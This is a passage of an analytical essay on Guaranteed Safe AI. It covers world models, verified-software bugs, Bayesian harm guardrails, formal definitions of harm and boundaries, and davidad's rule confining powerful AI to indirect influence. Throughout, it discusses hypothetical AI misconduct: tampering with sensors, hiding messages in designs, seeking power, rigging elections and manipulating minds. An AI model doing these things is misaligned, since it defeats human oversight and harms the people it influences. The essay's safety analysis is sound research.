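Hatfield-Dodds was harshest in the talk about DNA synthesis, saying that proving a sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed this. They assumed that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and wanted a proof that the machine could make nothing else. That is far easier to prove, and such a machine would be valuable. But the proof would guarantee only that the machine keeps to the list, and the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

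### Predicting as well as the AI

Some critics of GS AI argue that a useful world model would have to predict the world nearly as well as the AI it checks. Suppose an AI submits a program that will run on an internet-connected computer, and the specification forbids damage to other machines. A commenter under Dickson's essay imagined such a program making a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. If the world model omits the bug, it is unsound. It could be made sound by assuming that any request might break any server, but the gatekeeper would then have to block every program that uses the network. To tell harmful programs from harmless ones, the model has to include the bug, so its builder has to be about as good as the AI at finding bugs.

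The usual reply is that the model needs to predict only the variables in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. A weak player with a small computer can check a grandmaster's claim of checkmate in three moves by trying every possible reply. In the same way, engineers can use the battery model to check a plan from a controller that uses far more information about electricity markets than they have.

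The critics and the defenders seem to have different specifications in mind. A small model is enough for "the cells stay below 50°C", but almost anything in the world might matter for "nobody comes to harm", and checking then loses most of its advantage over planning.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI is dangerous, because the worst scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI may have learned how the world works without anyone being able to extract that knowledge in a form that people can audit. The AI also needs to predict only the results of the plan it intends to carry out, while the verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might choose. And if the AI being verified wrote the model, it could leave out the outcome it was aiming for. Ammann therefore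 wants narrower AI systems to help human experts write the models, and wants people to be able to audit the result.

### Verified software that failed

Software should be the easiest place to get the assumptions right, because people built both the program and most of its surroundings. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how well the assumptions held for three systems with machine-checked proofs. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each keep data consistent across several servers and had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The researchers read the code and tested it with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and simulated disk errors.

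The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They found none in the protocols, the complex rules that keep the servers in agreement, although they looked specifically for protocol bugs, which are common in mature unverified systems. The proofs had apparently prevented bugs in the part they covered.

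The other bugs were often serious, and nine of the eleven in the shim layer made servers crash or hang. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer one. The duplicated packet was in *W* but not in *M*. Verdi erased its old backup of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Another crash occurred in code generated from the verified part, when a server tried to catch up after missing more than 500,000 requests. A function ran out of memory because the proof did not cover memory use.

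IronFleet's specification had a different flaw. It didn't require the system to avoid carrying out the same request twice, although the developers had written code to prevent this. The researchers disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

Fonseca and colleagues note that three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample. They also concentrated on the source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults in other components that the proofs relied on. Some findings are encouraging. The faulty interfaces were typically only a few hundred lines long, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer. The researchers also built testing tools that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A proof can therefore make testing more effective by showing which assumptions to test. Testing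 them is much easier when they concern a network protocol with a published standard than when they concern an economy or a person.

seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, has an unusually clear list of its own assumptions. In the original work, Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware were correct. The developers have since removed the compiler from the list on some processors, by verifying the machine code that it produces. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof still takes on trust about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of boot code. It also assumes that the hardware works correctly and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory.

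The confidentiality proof, which shows that secrets don't leak, makes a more troubling assumption, that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers say that it doesn't. The proof covers channels through the kernel's own storage but not timing, where a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes. The developers consider this gap normal, because proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

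Having only a short list of known gaps is excellent when the danger is accidents, but less reassuring against an intelligent opponent, who can concentrate on those gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose extending verification down to processors, memory and sensors that would reveal tampering. Each extension probably makes an attack harder, but there will always be a lowest layer whose behaviour somebody has to assume.

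### Noticing that the model is wrong

A monitor that detects when events contradict the model can hand control to the backup controller. In the battery example, suppose the cells warm by at most three more degrees after the backup cuts the current. The backup can then keep them below 50°C if it takes over before they reach 47°C. In the model, the cells warm by at most half a degree per minute, and the gatekeeper checks two minutes ahead, so it lets the advanced controller continue only while the cells are at 46°C or below.

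Suppose the model is wrong and the cells warm by 0.8 degrees per minute. In the worst case they start a minute at 46°C and end it at 46.8°C. The monitor detects the discrepancy and the backup cuts the current. The temperature peaks at 49.8°C, so nothing overheats even though the model is unsound.

Handing over to the backup controller works here because the error showed up in the readings while there was still time to act. It also depends on the backup's own model, whose figure of three degrees of further warming might be wrong for the same reason as the half degree. Some actions leave no safe state to return to. If a laboratory releases a molecule designed by an AI and it turns out to be dangerous, or if a secret leaks, a backup controller can't undo the damage.

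Shorter time horizons are meant to help in a similar way. Dickson complains that guarantees about the physical world will at best cover short periods. Ammann replies that this may be enough if the verifier checks the system again after each period. This is reasonable for the battery, but the checks could miss harm that builds up slowly. Each hour of discharging might pass its check while ageing the cells a little, until they warm by more than the model allows. A proof about the first hour would be nearly useless for a bridge or vaccine design, whose effects continue for decades after the gatekeeper approves it.

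### Letting the data choose the model

The methods so far depend on people settling on one model, or a set of models, that covers what can happen. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with many theories of the world and uses observations to work out how plausible each one is. It then bounds the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory that is.

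They compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If the committee takes a vote, the correct member may be outvoted. If it adopts the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk, the true risk can't exceed that estimate, but the committee will probably forbid everything. The compromise is to use the estimate of the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible.

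Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers according to how well the theory predicted the data. The result is the theory's posterior probability. The method ranks the theories by posterior, from highest to lowest, and counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all the theories ranked above it.

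Let *p* be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of error that people will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δ*p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

This bound holds even if the world changes over time or the agent's own actions affect the data. The paper also proves a simpler bound for independent samples from a fixed source. In that case, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the harm it predicts and uses the theory with the highest product. The simpler bound is certain to hold once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data that takes.

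As a small example of how α works, consider three theories with posteriors of 90%, 9.99% and 0.01%, which give an action a 0.001%, 0.1% and 40% probability of causing harm. The weighted average is about 0.015%, a risk many people would accept. With an α of one in 100,000, the least likely theory still counts as plausible, so the bound is 40% and the guardrail blocks the action. Raising α to one in a thousand excludes that theory and lowers the bound to 0.1%.

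To choose α correctly, people need to know at least roughly the true theory's prior probability, *p*. If *p* was one in a thousand and they accept a 1% chance of error, α has to be below one in 100,000. If they can't put a minimum on *p*, they can still run the guardrail, but they can't state a confidence level for it.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards. If a reward is too high, an explosion kills the agent and ends the game, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. The possible theories were 1,024 patterns of reward, which were equally likely at the start and always included the true one. They ran 10,000 games per setting. When α was very small, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent died often, because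 the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions. At values in between, the method did about as well as using the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. To be 95% confident in this game, α would have to be below about five in 100,000, which is near the cautious end, where the agent can hardly act.

The theorem also assumes that the true theory is among the hypotheses, with a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay on the result, argues that this assumption restates the safety problem, because anyone who could verify it by showing that the hypotheses include an adequate model of the world would already have most of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. In the notation used above, the assumption is again *W* ⊆ *M*.

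If the assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but a weaker result does. Bengio and colleagues remark that with independent samples, belief will still concentrate on whichever theories come closest to the truth overall. Overall closeness depends mostly on ordinary events, so one of these theories could predict a million normal days almost perfectly and give no chance to the one disaster that matters.

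Including more theories makes the assumption more believable than it is for a single handmade model. A very broad class might include every theory that a computer program could express. But the prior must then be spread across all of them. If a theory that takes *k* bits to write down gets a prior of 2⁻ᵏ, a true theory of only 1,000 bits has a prior of about one in 10³⁰¹. For 99% confidence, α would have to be around one in 10³⁰³. Almost any theory that the data haven't flatly contradicted would then count as plausible, including theories in which harmless actions end in catastrophe. The circularity is therefore avoidable in principle, but the guardrail would permit almost nothing. Exact calculation over so many theories is also infeasible, so a neural network would have to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent doesn't learn to exploit that network's errors.

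The paper appeared at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI. That year, Bengio and others published a broader proposal, Scientist AI, which centers on a system that explains and predicts but has no goals, with a bound of this kind as a guardrail. According to *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, they acknowledge that people could easily turn such a predictor into an agent by adding software around it. A theorem about how the predictor was trained can't prevent this.

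The system's data may also fit two theories, one of when harm happens and one of when the sensors record harm. The two make identical predictions as long as the sensors work, so no amount of data collected while they work can separate them. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α very probably keeps both theories under consideration, so the guardrail can block a first attempt to tamper with the sensors, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm. They leave open how to produce the data about harm that the system would need to learn this.

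## Whether safety can be specified, and the hard case of influence on minds

Even a perfect world model only predicts outcomes. Someone still has to decide which outcomes are acceptable and specify them formally. This was easy for the grid controller, since everyone wants supply to cover demand. It is much harder for a system that could affect almost anything, including what people believe.

Joe Collman, who objected to the name "guaranteed safe" in the 2024 discussion of the paper, also raised this problem. He had seen no plausible case that any safety specification would be both sufficient and achievable. "The system never sends a message longer than one megabyte" is achievable, but a system that obeys it can still be dangerous. "The system does nothing that wise people would regret" might be sufficient, but nobody knows how to write it in a formal language. Collman thought a specification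 good enough to rely on would not be significantly easier to find than one for ambitious value alignment, in which case GS AI would not avoid the difficulty of value alignment.

### What people can write down

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by the safety they would provide, as they do verifiers and world models.

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition |
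| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Logical rules in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Rules that an AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety, which take great effort to write |
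| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |

The grid rule is at level 3, and level 7 would mean specifying human values in full. The dilemma is whether anything below level 7 is enough for a very capable system that acts in the open world.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that safety is hard to specify, and give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts, and the world model would have to include them all. For example, aspirin is a reasonable suggestion for a headache unless the person has a bleeding disorder. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about the borderline cases.

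One shortcut is to specify something measurable in place of harm, such as whether users say afterwards that the advice helped. This may work well until a capable system searches for advice that scores highly. It will then tend to find advice that scores well without serving the real goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proof would not prevent this, because it would only show that the advice scores well. A more capable system therefore needs a more accurate specification.

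Developers could also try to learn the specification from human behaviour. But different preferences can produce the same behaviour, so even unlimited data may not show which preferences a person has. Someone who buys a salad every day may love salad or may just hate the queue for hot food.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that these problems affect most approaches to AI safety, because most need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that an explicit specification can at least be inspected, whereas it is often unclear how a set of written principles affects the behaviour of a model trained on them. But Collman doubted that any specification would hold up under that inspection.

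### A definition of harm

An appendix to the 2024 paper proposes a general definition of harm. It starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how they affect one another. With such a model, people can work out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Dalrymple and colleagues then add a utility between 0 and 1 for every outcome, and a "default utility" for what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if both of these conditions hold:

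1. The action leads to an outcome with a utility below the default.
2. A different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the grid controller cuts off a bakery for an hour and the day's dough spoils. The baker's utility is 0.4, below the default of 0.8 for an ordinary day. If the controller had kept the gas unit running, the baker would have had an ordinary day. Both conditions hold, so the controller harmed the baker. If a storm had brought down the bakery's power line that morning, the dough would have spoiled whatever the controller did, and the controller would have caused no harm.

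Suppose the baker had instead chosen a cheap tariff that allows occasional interruptions, so the engineers set the default at 0.4. The utility is no longer below the default, so the same spoiled dough doesn't count as harm. That may be right, but it follows from the engineers' choice of default, not from the causal model. A high default has the opposite effect. If the default for a patient is good health, an AI that could have cured the patient but did nothing counts as having caused harm.

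The definition has a deeper problem with influence on minds. Suppose an AI persuades someone to leave the religion they grew up in. Beforehand they would have rated that outcome at 0.2, but a year later they rate it at 0.9. If the default utility is 0.6, the AI harmed them by their earlier rating but not by their later one. The definition takes utilities as given, so it can't determine which rating to use. Always using the later one would be dangerous, because an AI could then do anything to people as long as it also made them glad about it.

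Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition as a starting point. Covering all the utilities and later consequences in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Safety without all of human values

Davidad hopes to avoid most of this by specifying much less. His post *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) proposes to "de-pessimize", which means specifying that no catastrophe occurs, plus perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. Humanity would then have more time to work out what it wants from AI in the long run.

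This plan depends on what davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. "Deontic" refers to what is permitted or forbidden. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of features of the world's history over a limited period with three properties. People can understand the features. If all of them stay close to zero, where a negative value indicates a violation, humanity very probably survives. And it is feasible to keep them there. Davidad expected there to be a property *Q* such that

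everything our considered values would endorse ⇒ *Q* ⇒ the AI doesn't kill everyone.

A future that satisfied all our values would therefore satisfy *Q*, but *Q* would be far simpler than those values. *Q* might also require a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. Davidad cited law as a precedent, since societies have greatly reduced some kinds of harm by drawing clear lines around them without agreeing on what makes a good life.

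He has also compared the idea to protecting someone's hearing. You don't have to understand music to know that their ears are safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. The analogy works because loudness is easy to measure and closely related to ear damage, but nobody has a comparable way to measure what a sentence does to a mind.

Even physical catastrophe can be hard to define. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* imagined a future in which self-replicating machines have turned the world into computers, which run a complicated calculation based on recordings of the old world. Humanity might be extinct in that future, or people might be living on as software. Forbidding all such futures could sacrifice a great deal of value, while allowing them could permit many kinds of catastrophe. Davidad confirmed that he had a temporary arrangement in mind, in which the system would block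 powerful AIs that people hadn't approved. That makes the definition easier, because a rule that lasts only a few years can forbid things that people might want later.

Davidad has since marked the 2022 post as largely outdated and replaced it with the plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, but its central hope remains. Ammann writes that GS AI will often specify which states a system must avoid in a particular context, which is more modest than specifying human preferences in full.

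### Boundaries

Davidad's main candidate for *Q* was a rule against violating boundaries. When *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* explained how such a rule could serve as a minimal morality for the first powerful AI systems, he endorsed the idea as "my current best hope for deontic sufficiency".

A boundary separates a living thing from its surroundings, as a membrane does for a cell, or skin and senses do for a person. Stabbing someone or infecting them with a virus crosses their boundary without permission. An AI could perhaps learn to avoid such acts without knowing anything about what people enjoy or admire.

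Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), gave the idea a mathematical form. He divided the world at each moment *t* into four parts:

- *V*, the "viscera", is the inside of the living thing.
- *P*, the passive boundary, is the part that the surroundings mostly control, such as what a person sees and hears.
- *A*, the active boundary, is the part that the inside mostly controls, such as speech and movement.
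- *E*, the environment, is everything else.

If the boundary is intact, the environment affects the inside only through *P*, and the inside affects the environment only through *A*. Critch measures inward leakage, or "infiltration", by adding up or averaging over time the quantity

I(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ).

This is the amount of information the environment gives about the person's next state and actions, beyond what their present state, actions and perceptions already give. It is zero if every outside influence arrives through perception.

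For example, suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and makes someone think "heads" or "tails" accordingly. If it does this through an electrode in the brain, the infiltration is one bit, because the person's next thought depends completely on the result and nothing they see or hear reveals it. If a loudspeaker announces the result instead, the person's perceptions already contain it, so the environment adds nothing further and the infiltration is zero.

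*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plainer account of Critch's idea, defines a boundary violation as infiltration. (A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest.) It lists murder as a violation of a physical boundary and mind control as a violation of an informational one.

Critics have found cases where a rule against crossing boundaries gives the wrong answer. In the exchange under *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, one critic pointed out that surgeons rightly cut people open. The reply was that the patient has consented. Critch makes a similar exception for two single-celled organisms that open up to exchange DNA, because each decides to open.

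The same critic then imagined an AI that takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and stops working. Everyone starves, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. The defender suggested that the AI would be breaking a promise, and that breaking a promise takes something from the person who relied on it. This is a reasonable ethical argument, but Critch's formula would not detect a broken promise. Patching the rule for each new case also makes it less simple, and simplicity was the reason for choosing boundaries.

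The rule would also prevent an AI from doing some good. According to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, davidad accepted that an AI under this rule probably couldn't stop people from dying of cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary, though it could protect them from violence and pandemics. This limitation seems acceptable for a minimal morality.

### Changing someone's mind

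Collman thought a rule about boundaries was probably achievable but clearly not sufficient, and suggested that researchers test their ideas on mental influence. He asked what specification would allow him "to radically change my ideas, but not to be driven insane".

If two people each talk to an AI every evening for a month, one might realize that her political views rested on a mistake and abandon them, while the other might come to believe that his family are impostors. Both conversations reached them through perception, as words on a screen, so the infiltration is zero in each case, as with the loudspeaker. Critch's measure does detect an electrode in the brain, but it doesn't distinguish between these two conversations. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* made much the same point, that it is little comfort to know that an attacker can hijack you only through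 the channels you left open.

Another part of Critch's theory, which might help here, describes a living thing as following a decision rule. The rule takes the living thing's present internal state, actions and perceptions and gives the probabilities of its next internal state and actions. A living thing survives as a decision-maker for as long as the rule describes it well. Perhaps a good conversation influences a person through their decision rule, while a harmful one makes the rule stop describing them well. This fits the common belief that persuasion should appeal to someone's reason.

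But the decision rule describes how a person actually responds, and Critch warns that its accuracy does not measure how well they decide. If a month of flattery can lead a man into a delusion, an accurate decision rule for him includes that weakness, and the flattery works through the rule. To rule out the flattery, the specification would need to describe how he *ought* to respond. That requires a theory of good reasoning, and probably of what is good for him, which the deontic sufficiency hypothesis was supposed to make unnecessary.

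Simpler rules fail too. Forbidding large changes of belief would have stopped the woman from correcting her mistake. Requiring consent works for surgery because the surgeon can say beforehand what will happen, but someone who agrees to a conversation usually doesn't know what they will believe at the end.

A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* thought that the extreme case, in which AI-driven persuasion leaves everyone effectively insane, was among the hardest catastrophes to specify. Checking whether an AI's argument is misleading people would require knowing either what people truly value or what counts as sound philosophical reasoning, and nobody has formalised either.

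Davidad replied that his system would never accept arguments about what people should want. The superintelligence would submit a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification, which is a purely factual claim. People would argue about values while drafting the specification, with help from AI assistants no smarter than themselves. This would remove one opportunity for manipulation, but it doesn't define harmful persuasion, so the specification still couldn't forbid plans that cause it.

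Conversations with AI can already do serious damage. Psychiatric Times (2025) reported that chatbots often validate whatever users think, because companies design them to hold people's attention, and that they have worsened delusions and encouraged self-harm. The harm was unintended, and these chatbots were far less capable than the systems GS AI is meant for.

Clinicians can recognise some of the damage without a formal definition. In an interview in Psychiatric Times (2026), the researchers Monperrus and Stenqvist proposed testing chatbots with statistical models based on rubrics that clinicians write and other clinicians could examine and dispute. The rubrics would cover failures such as reinforcing distorted thinking or not directing someone towards human help. This looks like a good way to find bad chatbots, but it is still a form of testing. It can only find the patterns that clinicians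 thought to include, so a system that can invent new kinds of manipulation could pass.

### Too cautious to be useful

People who don't trust any single specification can use many. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them, so a gatekeeper could release only actions that are acceptable under nearly all the specifications. With enough specifications, one might rule out manipulation that the others permit.

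Collman expected this to end in paralysis. Suppose there are 100 candidate specifications, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless plan. The chance that all 100 accept the plan is only about 0.6%. If the gatekeeper requires just 95 to accept, the chance rises to about 62%, but the gatekeeper will then also release a dangerous plan that only five specifications reject. Real specifications would share many of their mistakes, so the numbers would differ, but accepting more harmless plans by lowering the threshold would still risk releasing dangerous ones.

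The system might do nothing, or it might lock the world into whichever path looks least harmful, because the surest way to prevent every listed harm is to leave very little to chance. An AI that had to keep the risk of war extremely low could do so by controlling what everyone reads. Collman noted that the least harmful path wouldn't be a utopia, because the specifications would describe what is safe but not what is desirable.

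Davidad agreed that doing nothing was the most likely way for the approach to fail, but thought some valuable and ambitious tasks could probably avoid that failure. His example was building robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. He conceded that such tasks might not be enough to end the period in which somebody else could build a catastrophic AI.

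The example is convincing for robots and roofs. It also shows that davidad makes conversation specifiable by scripting it, which removes nearly everything people find useful in talking to an AI.

### Penalties for unnecessary control

Davidad proposed several features for the AI's objective to guard against lock-in. *A list of core AI safety problems* suggests that the AI should get no extra credit once its chance of success reaches a reasonable level, such as 98%. Otherwise it would nearly always have a reason to seek more power, since more power could make success slightly more certain.

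In the 2024 discussion, he also proposed penalising the AI for fixing facts that its task doesn't require it to fix. Some of the ways the future might go without the AI's intervention happen to meet the goal, and the AI should make the world resemble that set of futures as closely as possible. The usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they match.

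Suppose the goal is for every roof in a town to have solar panels. Among the futures in which this happens anyway, the mayor wins the next election 60% of the time. An AI that installs the panels and leaves the election alone incurs no penalty for the election result, but one that makes sure the mayor wins raises the probability from 60% to 100% and incurs a penalty of log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.74 bits. The penalty therefore discourages the AI from rigging the election to protect the panels.

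Collman called the penalty a "two-edged sword". The specification leaves out much of what people care about, so they would want the AI to make some unlisted facts more likely, but the formula penalizes this helpful control in the same way as harmful control. For example, if the school roof leaks in 30% of the filtered futures, an AI that makes sure it doesn't leak incurs a penalty of about 0.51 bits.

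The penalty may also encourage influence on minds. In most towns where every roof has solar panels, people like solar power. Suppose a majority favours it in 90% of the filtered futures, but would do so in only 40% if robots installed the panels without changing anyone's opinion. Leaving opinions alone then incurs a penalty of about 1.1 bits, while persuading enough people to raise the 40% to 90% incurs none. The penalty is meant to prevent manipulation, but it would favour manipulation here unless the designers treated opinions separately.

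Davidad's 2023 list instead used as its baseline the course the world would take if no powerful AI acted. This avoids rewarding persuasion but gives the AI a reason to force people to behave as predicted. His remedy was to make the world model highly nondeterministic about human behaviour. He expected that the AI would then best limit the largest possible divergence from the baseline by leaving people alone, and that this would also steer it away from propaganda.

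A commenter asked how he would define "divergence", since almost anything an AI does will have unpredictable effects on people's lives. Installing a solar panel might delay a commuter, who then meets someone new and changes careers. The penalty must allow this but forbid a planned campaign to change people's careers. Only one other participant replied, and admitted that the reply didn't directly answer the question. So the specification lacks the definition it would need to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation.

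### Limiting how far ahead the AI cares

Davidad's fail-safe against lock-in was a time limit. If an AI's objective ignores everything that happens after, say, ten years, the AI gains nothing by controlling what happens later. *A list of core AI safety problems* describes this as a shutdown timer, with no part of the AI's reward depending on what happens after the timer runs out, so the AI has no reason to persuade anyone to extend it. People could then change course periodically.

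Collman asked whether this would also remove any guarantee about what happens after the limit. It would, unless the specification covers a longer period than the objective does. Suppose a coating on the solar panels starts to poison the soil after twelve years. A plan that uses it can still meet a ten-year specification. The AI could choose that coating without intending any harm, because it would have no reason to prefer one that stays safe for longer.

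The usual answer is that people can inspect the results when the time is up and set a better course. *A list of core AI safety problems* adds the condition that the specification must be good enough to keep most people "physically and mentally intact". A timer is sensible protection against a bad road or power plan, because people will still be able to recognise the mistake. It is much weaker protection against manipulation, which could impair the judgment they need to recognise it. The timer therefore depends on a specification of mental harm and can't replace it.

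### Giving up on conversation

Ammann does not recommend GS AI for chatbots because she considers natural language "such an open domain that formally specifying safety seems intractable". But she also says the approach is meant for systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology.

A commenter on Ammann's post saw a contradiction, calling this a good example of something GS AI would not handle unless the proposal was not to build such systems or to restrict them to tasks that people can verify. The commenter asked for a sound model of human psychology, and asked how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting that psychology. Ammann did not answer in that discussion. Someone else suggested limiting how much information people receive from the AI, but acknowledged that nobody knows how much is safe.

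There is no contradiction if GS AI is a way to *contain* such systems, which is how Ammann describes it. The gatekeeper then checks a power plan or a robot design, for which people can write specifications. It doesn't have to assess whether a conversation is healthy, because the AI never holds conversations.

The same reasoning supports davidad's rule that such systems should influence people's minds only through their agreed work. A rule that an AI may send messages only to a gatekeeper is far easier to write than a rule against harmful persuasion. The gatekeeper rule is crude, since it would also have kept the woman in the example from discovering her mistake. But people would still be affected by the power plans and robots that the AI designed, including the details it chose.

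## What it means to limit an AI to indirect influence

Under davidad's 2024 rule, ASL-4 systems may not have any mental influence on people until someone solves ambitious value alignment. The only exception is influence that would "factor through" the achievement of the system's pre-agreed goals.

The word "until" makes the rule temporary. The rule protects everyone, including the system's own developers and operators. Because people have to agree on the goals beforehand, an AI can't win them over first and get their agreement afterwards.

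An effect "factors through" a goal, in the mathematical phrase, if it depends only on how far the AI achieves the goal. Suppose an AI designs two footbridges that both carry the agreed load, but the railings of one spell out a political slogan when seen from the river. Both designs achieve the goal equally well, but they affect people's thoughts differently. The slogan's influence therefore doesn't factor through the goal, and the rule forbids it even though the AI never spoke to anyone.

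Read this strictly, the rule is extremely hard to satisfy. Every bridge has a colour, and if the goal doesn't specify one, the AI's choice between grey and green affects people in a way the goal doesn't account for. On a looser reading, the AI may not communicate with people but may affect them through anything they make with its output. This is much easier to enforce, because it only requires controlling the AI's channels, but it allows the slogan. Davidad probably meant the strict reading, since he counted messages hidden in engineering designs as a failure. A gatekeeper that blocks conversation and checks the bridge's strength enforces only the looser reading.

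### The case for the rule

In a January 2025 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Davidad explained where such a rule would fit. He divided AI development into three periods. In the first, already under way, the main danger was misuse, and developers could respond by monitoring their models and making them harder to trick. In the last, systems would be so capable that trying to contain them would be hubris, and only ambitious alignment would be enough. Between these would be a "critical period", when a serious effort could still contain a system. The system would be too dangerous to connect to the internet or even to talk to, because it might be very persuasive about damaging ideas or release malware that nobody could stop. He guessed that this period would last six or seven years, but stressed that any such forecast is very uncertain.

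The rule is meant for this middle period. By removing open conversation, it avoids the need to specify harmful persuasion.

Limiting an AI to indirect influence also leaves it a lot of useful work. Davidad's examples included finding new battery materials, deciding when to charge and discharge batteries on the electricity grid, and making clinical trials more efficient. He said balancing the grid cost about £3 billion a year, up from around half a billion ten years earlier. He also mentioned monoclonal antibodies, which are useful against many diseases but expensive, partly because biologists with doctorates have to supervise the bioreactors that make them. In each case, people can agree on a specification for one narrow use and benefit from the result without talking to the system that produced it.

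His estimates of how much work this covers have varied. In the 2025 interview he spoke of 15% of the economy. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he guessed that tasks with a suitably tight specification generate 5 to 12% of GDP. Even 5% of GDP would be an enormous industry. But the rule bars the most capable systems from teaching, counselling and giving advice, which many people would want from a superhuman AI.

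Income from safe, narrow uses also matters to the safety argument, because the rule protects people only if every developer who could break it keeps it. If one company locks its best system away and another sells a superhuman chatbot, the public is hardly any safer. Companies face a prisoner's dilemma if each does better by breaking the rule whatever the others do. Davidad hoped the income would turn this into a stag hunt, in which each company prefers to keep the rule as long as the others do. He argued that if people discount the future at about 5% a year, they could rationally agree to hold off on full superintelligence for about 12 years.

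### Which paths the rule cuts

Suppose an AI designs a cheaper battery. It could affect what people think about energy in two ways:

- output → mind: the AI writes to the energy minister and argues for more batteries.
- output → artefact → world → mind: a factory builds the battery, electricity becomes cheap at night, and people come to see petrol cars as old-fashioned.

The rule lets the AI influence people only indirectly, and on the strict reading it also rules out some indirect influence. The battery is allowed to change minds by storing electricity cheaply, since that was the goal, but not through other features the AI chose, such as the use of a metal from one particular country, which might change how people feel about that country.

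In principle, one could tell these influences apart by replacing the battery with another that meets the agreed goal equally well and seeing whether anyone's beliefs differ. Any difference is influence that didn't come from meeting the goal. But nobody can build both worlds, so the comparison has to take place inside a world model that includes people's minds. The loose version of the rule avoids this difficulty because it restricts only whom the AI can send messages to.

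What people think can also affect whether the AI achieves its goal. If the goal is to put solar panels on every roof, the owners have to consent, so the AI can do better by changing their opinions. Even if it can't communicate with them, it might choose to start with the houses of popular people so that the neighbours follow.

### A script, a bridge, a proof and a drug

Davidad's solar-panel robots would talk to people only from a script. A robot that says "please keep clear of the ladder" affects someone's mind directly, before it has achieved anything, so it breaks the rule as worded. People wrote the sentence, which is the defence for allowing it, but the AI still chooses when to say it, and that choice could matter. For example, a robot could say the approved line "this roof may be unsafe" only to the one owner who was thinking of refusing. To prevent this, the designers could also fix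 when the robot says each line, so that it has no more influence than a printed sign. It could, for instance, give the ladder warning whenever a sensor detects a person within two metres of the ladder.

Someone has to read a bridge design before the bridge can be built. An engineer who reads it learns from it, and may come to trust the AI or adopt its way of thinking about structures. This happens before the agreed goal is achieved, so the influence doesn't factor through that goal. A machine could check the design instead, but the people building the bridge would still need drawings. In practice, the rule needs either an exception for technical documents or a format that leaves the AI little freedom in what it writes.

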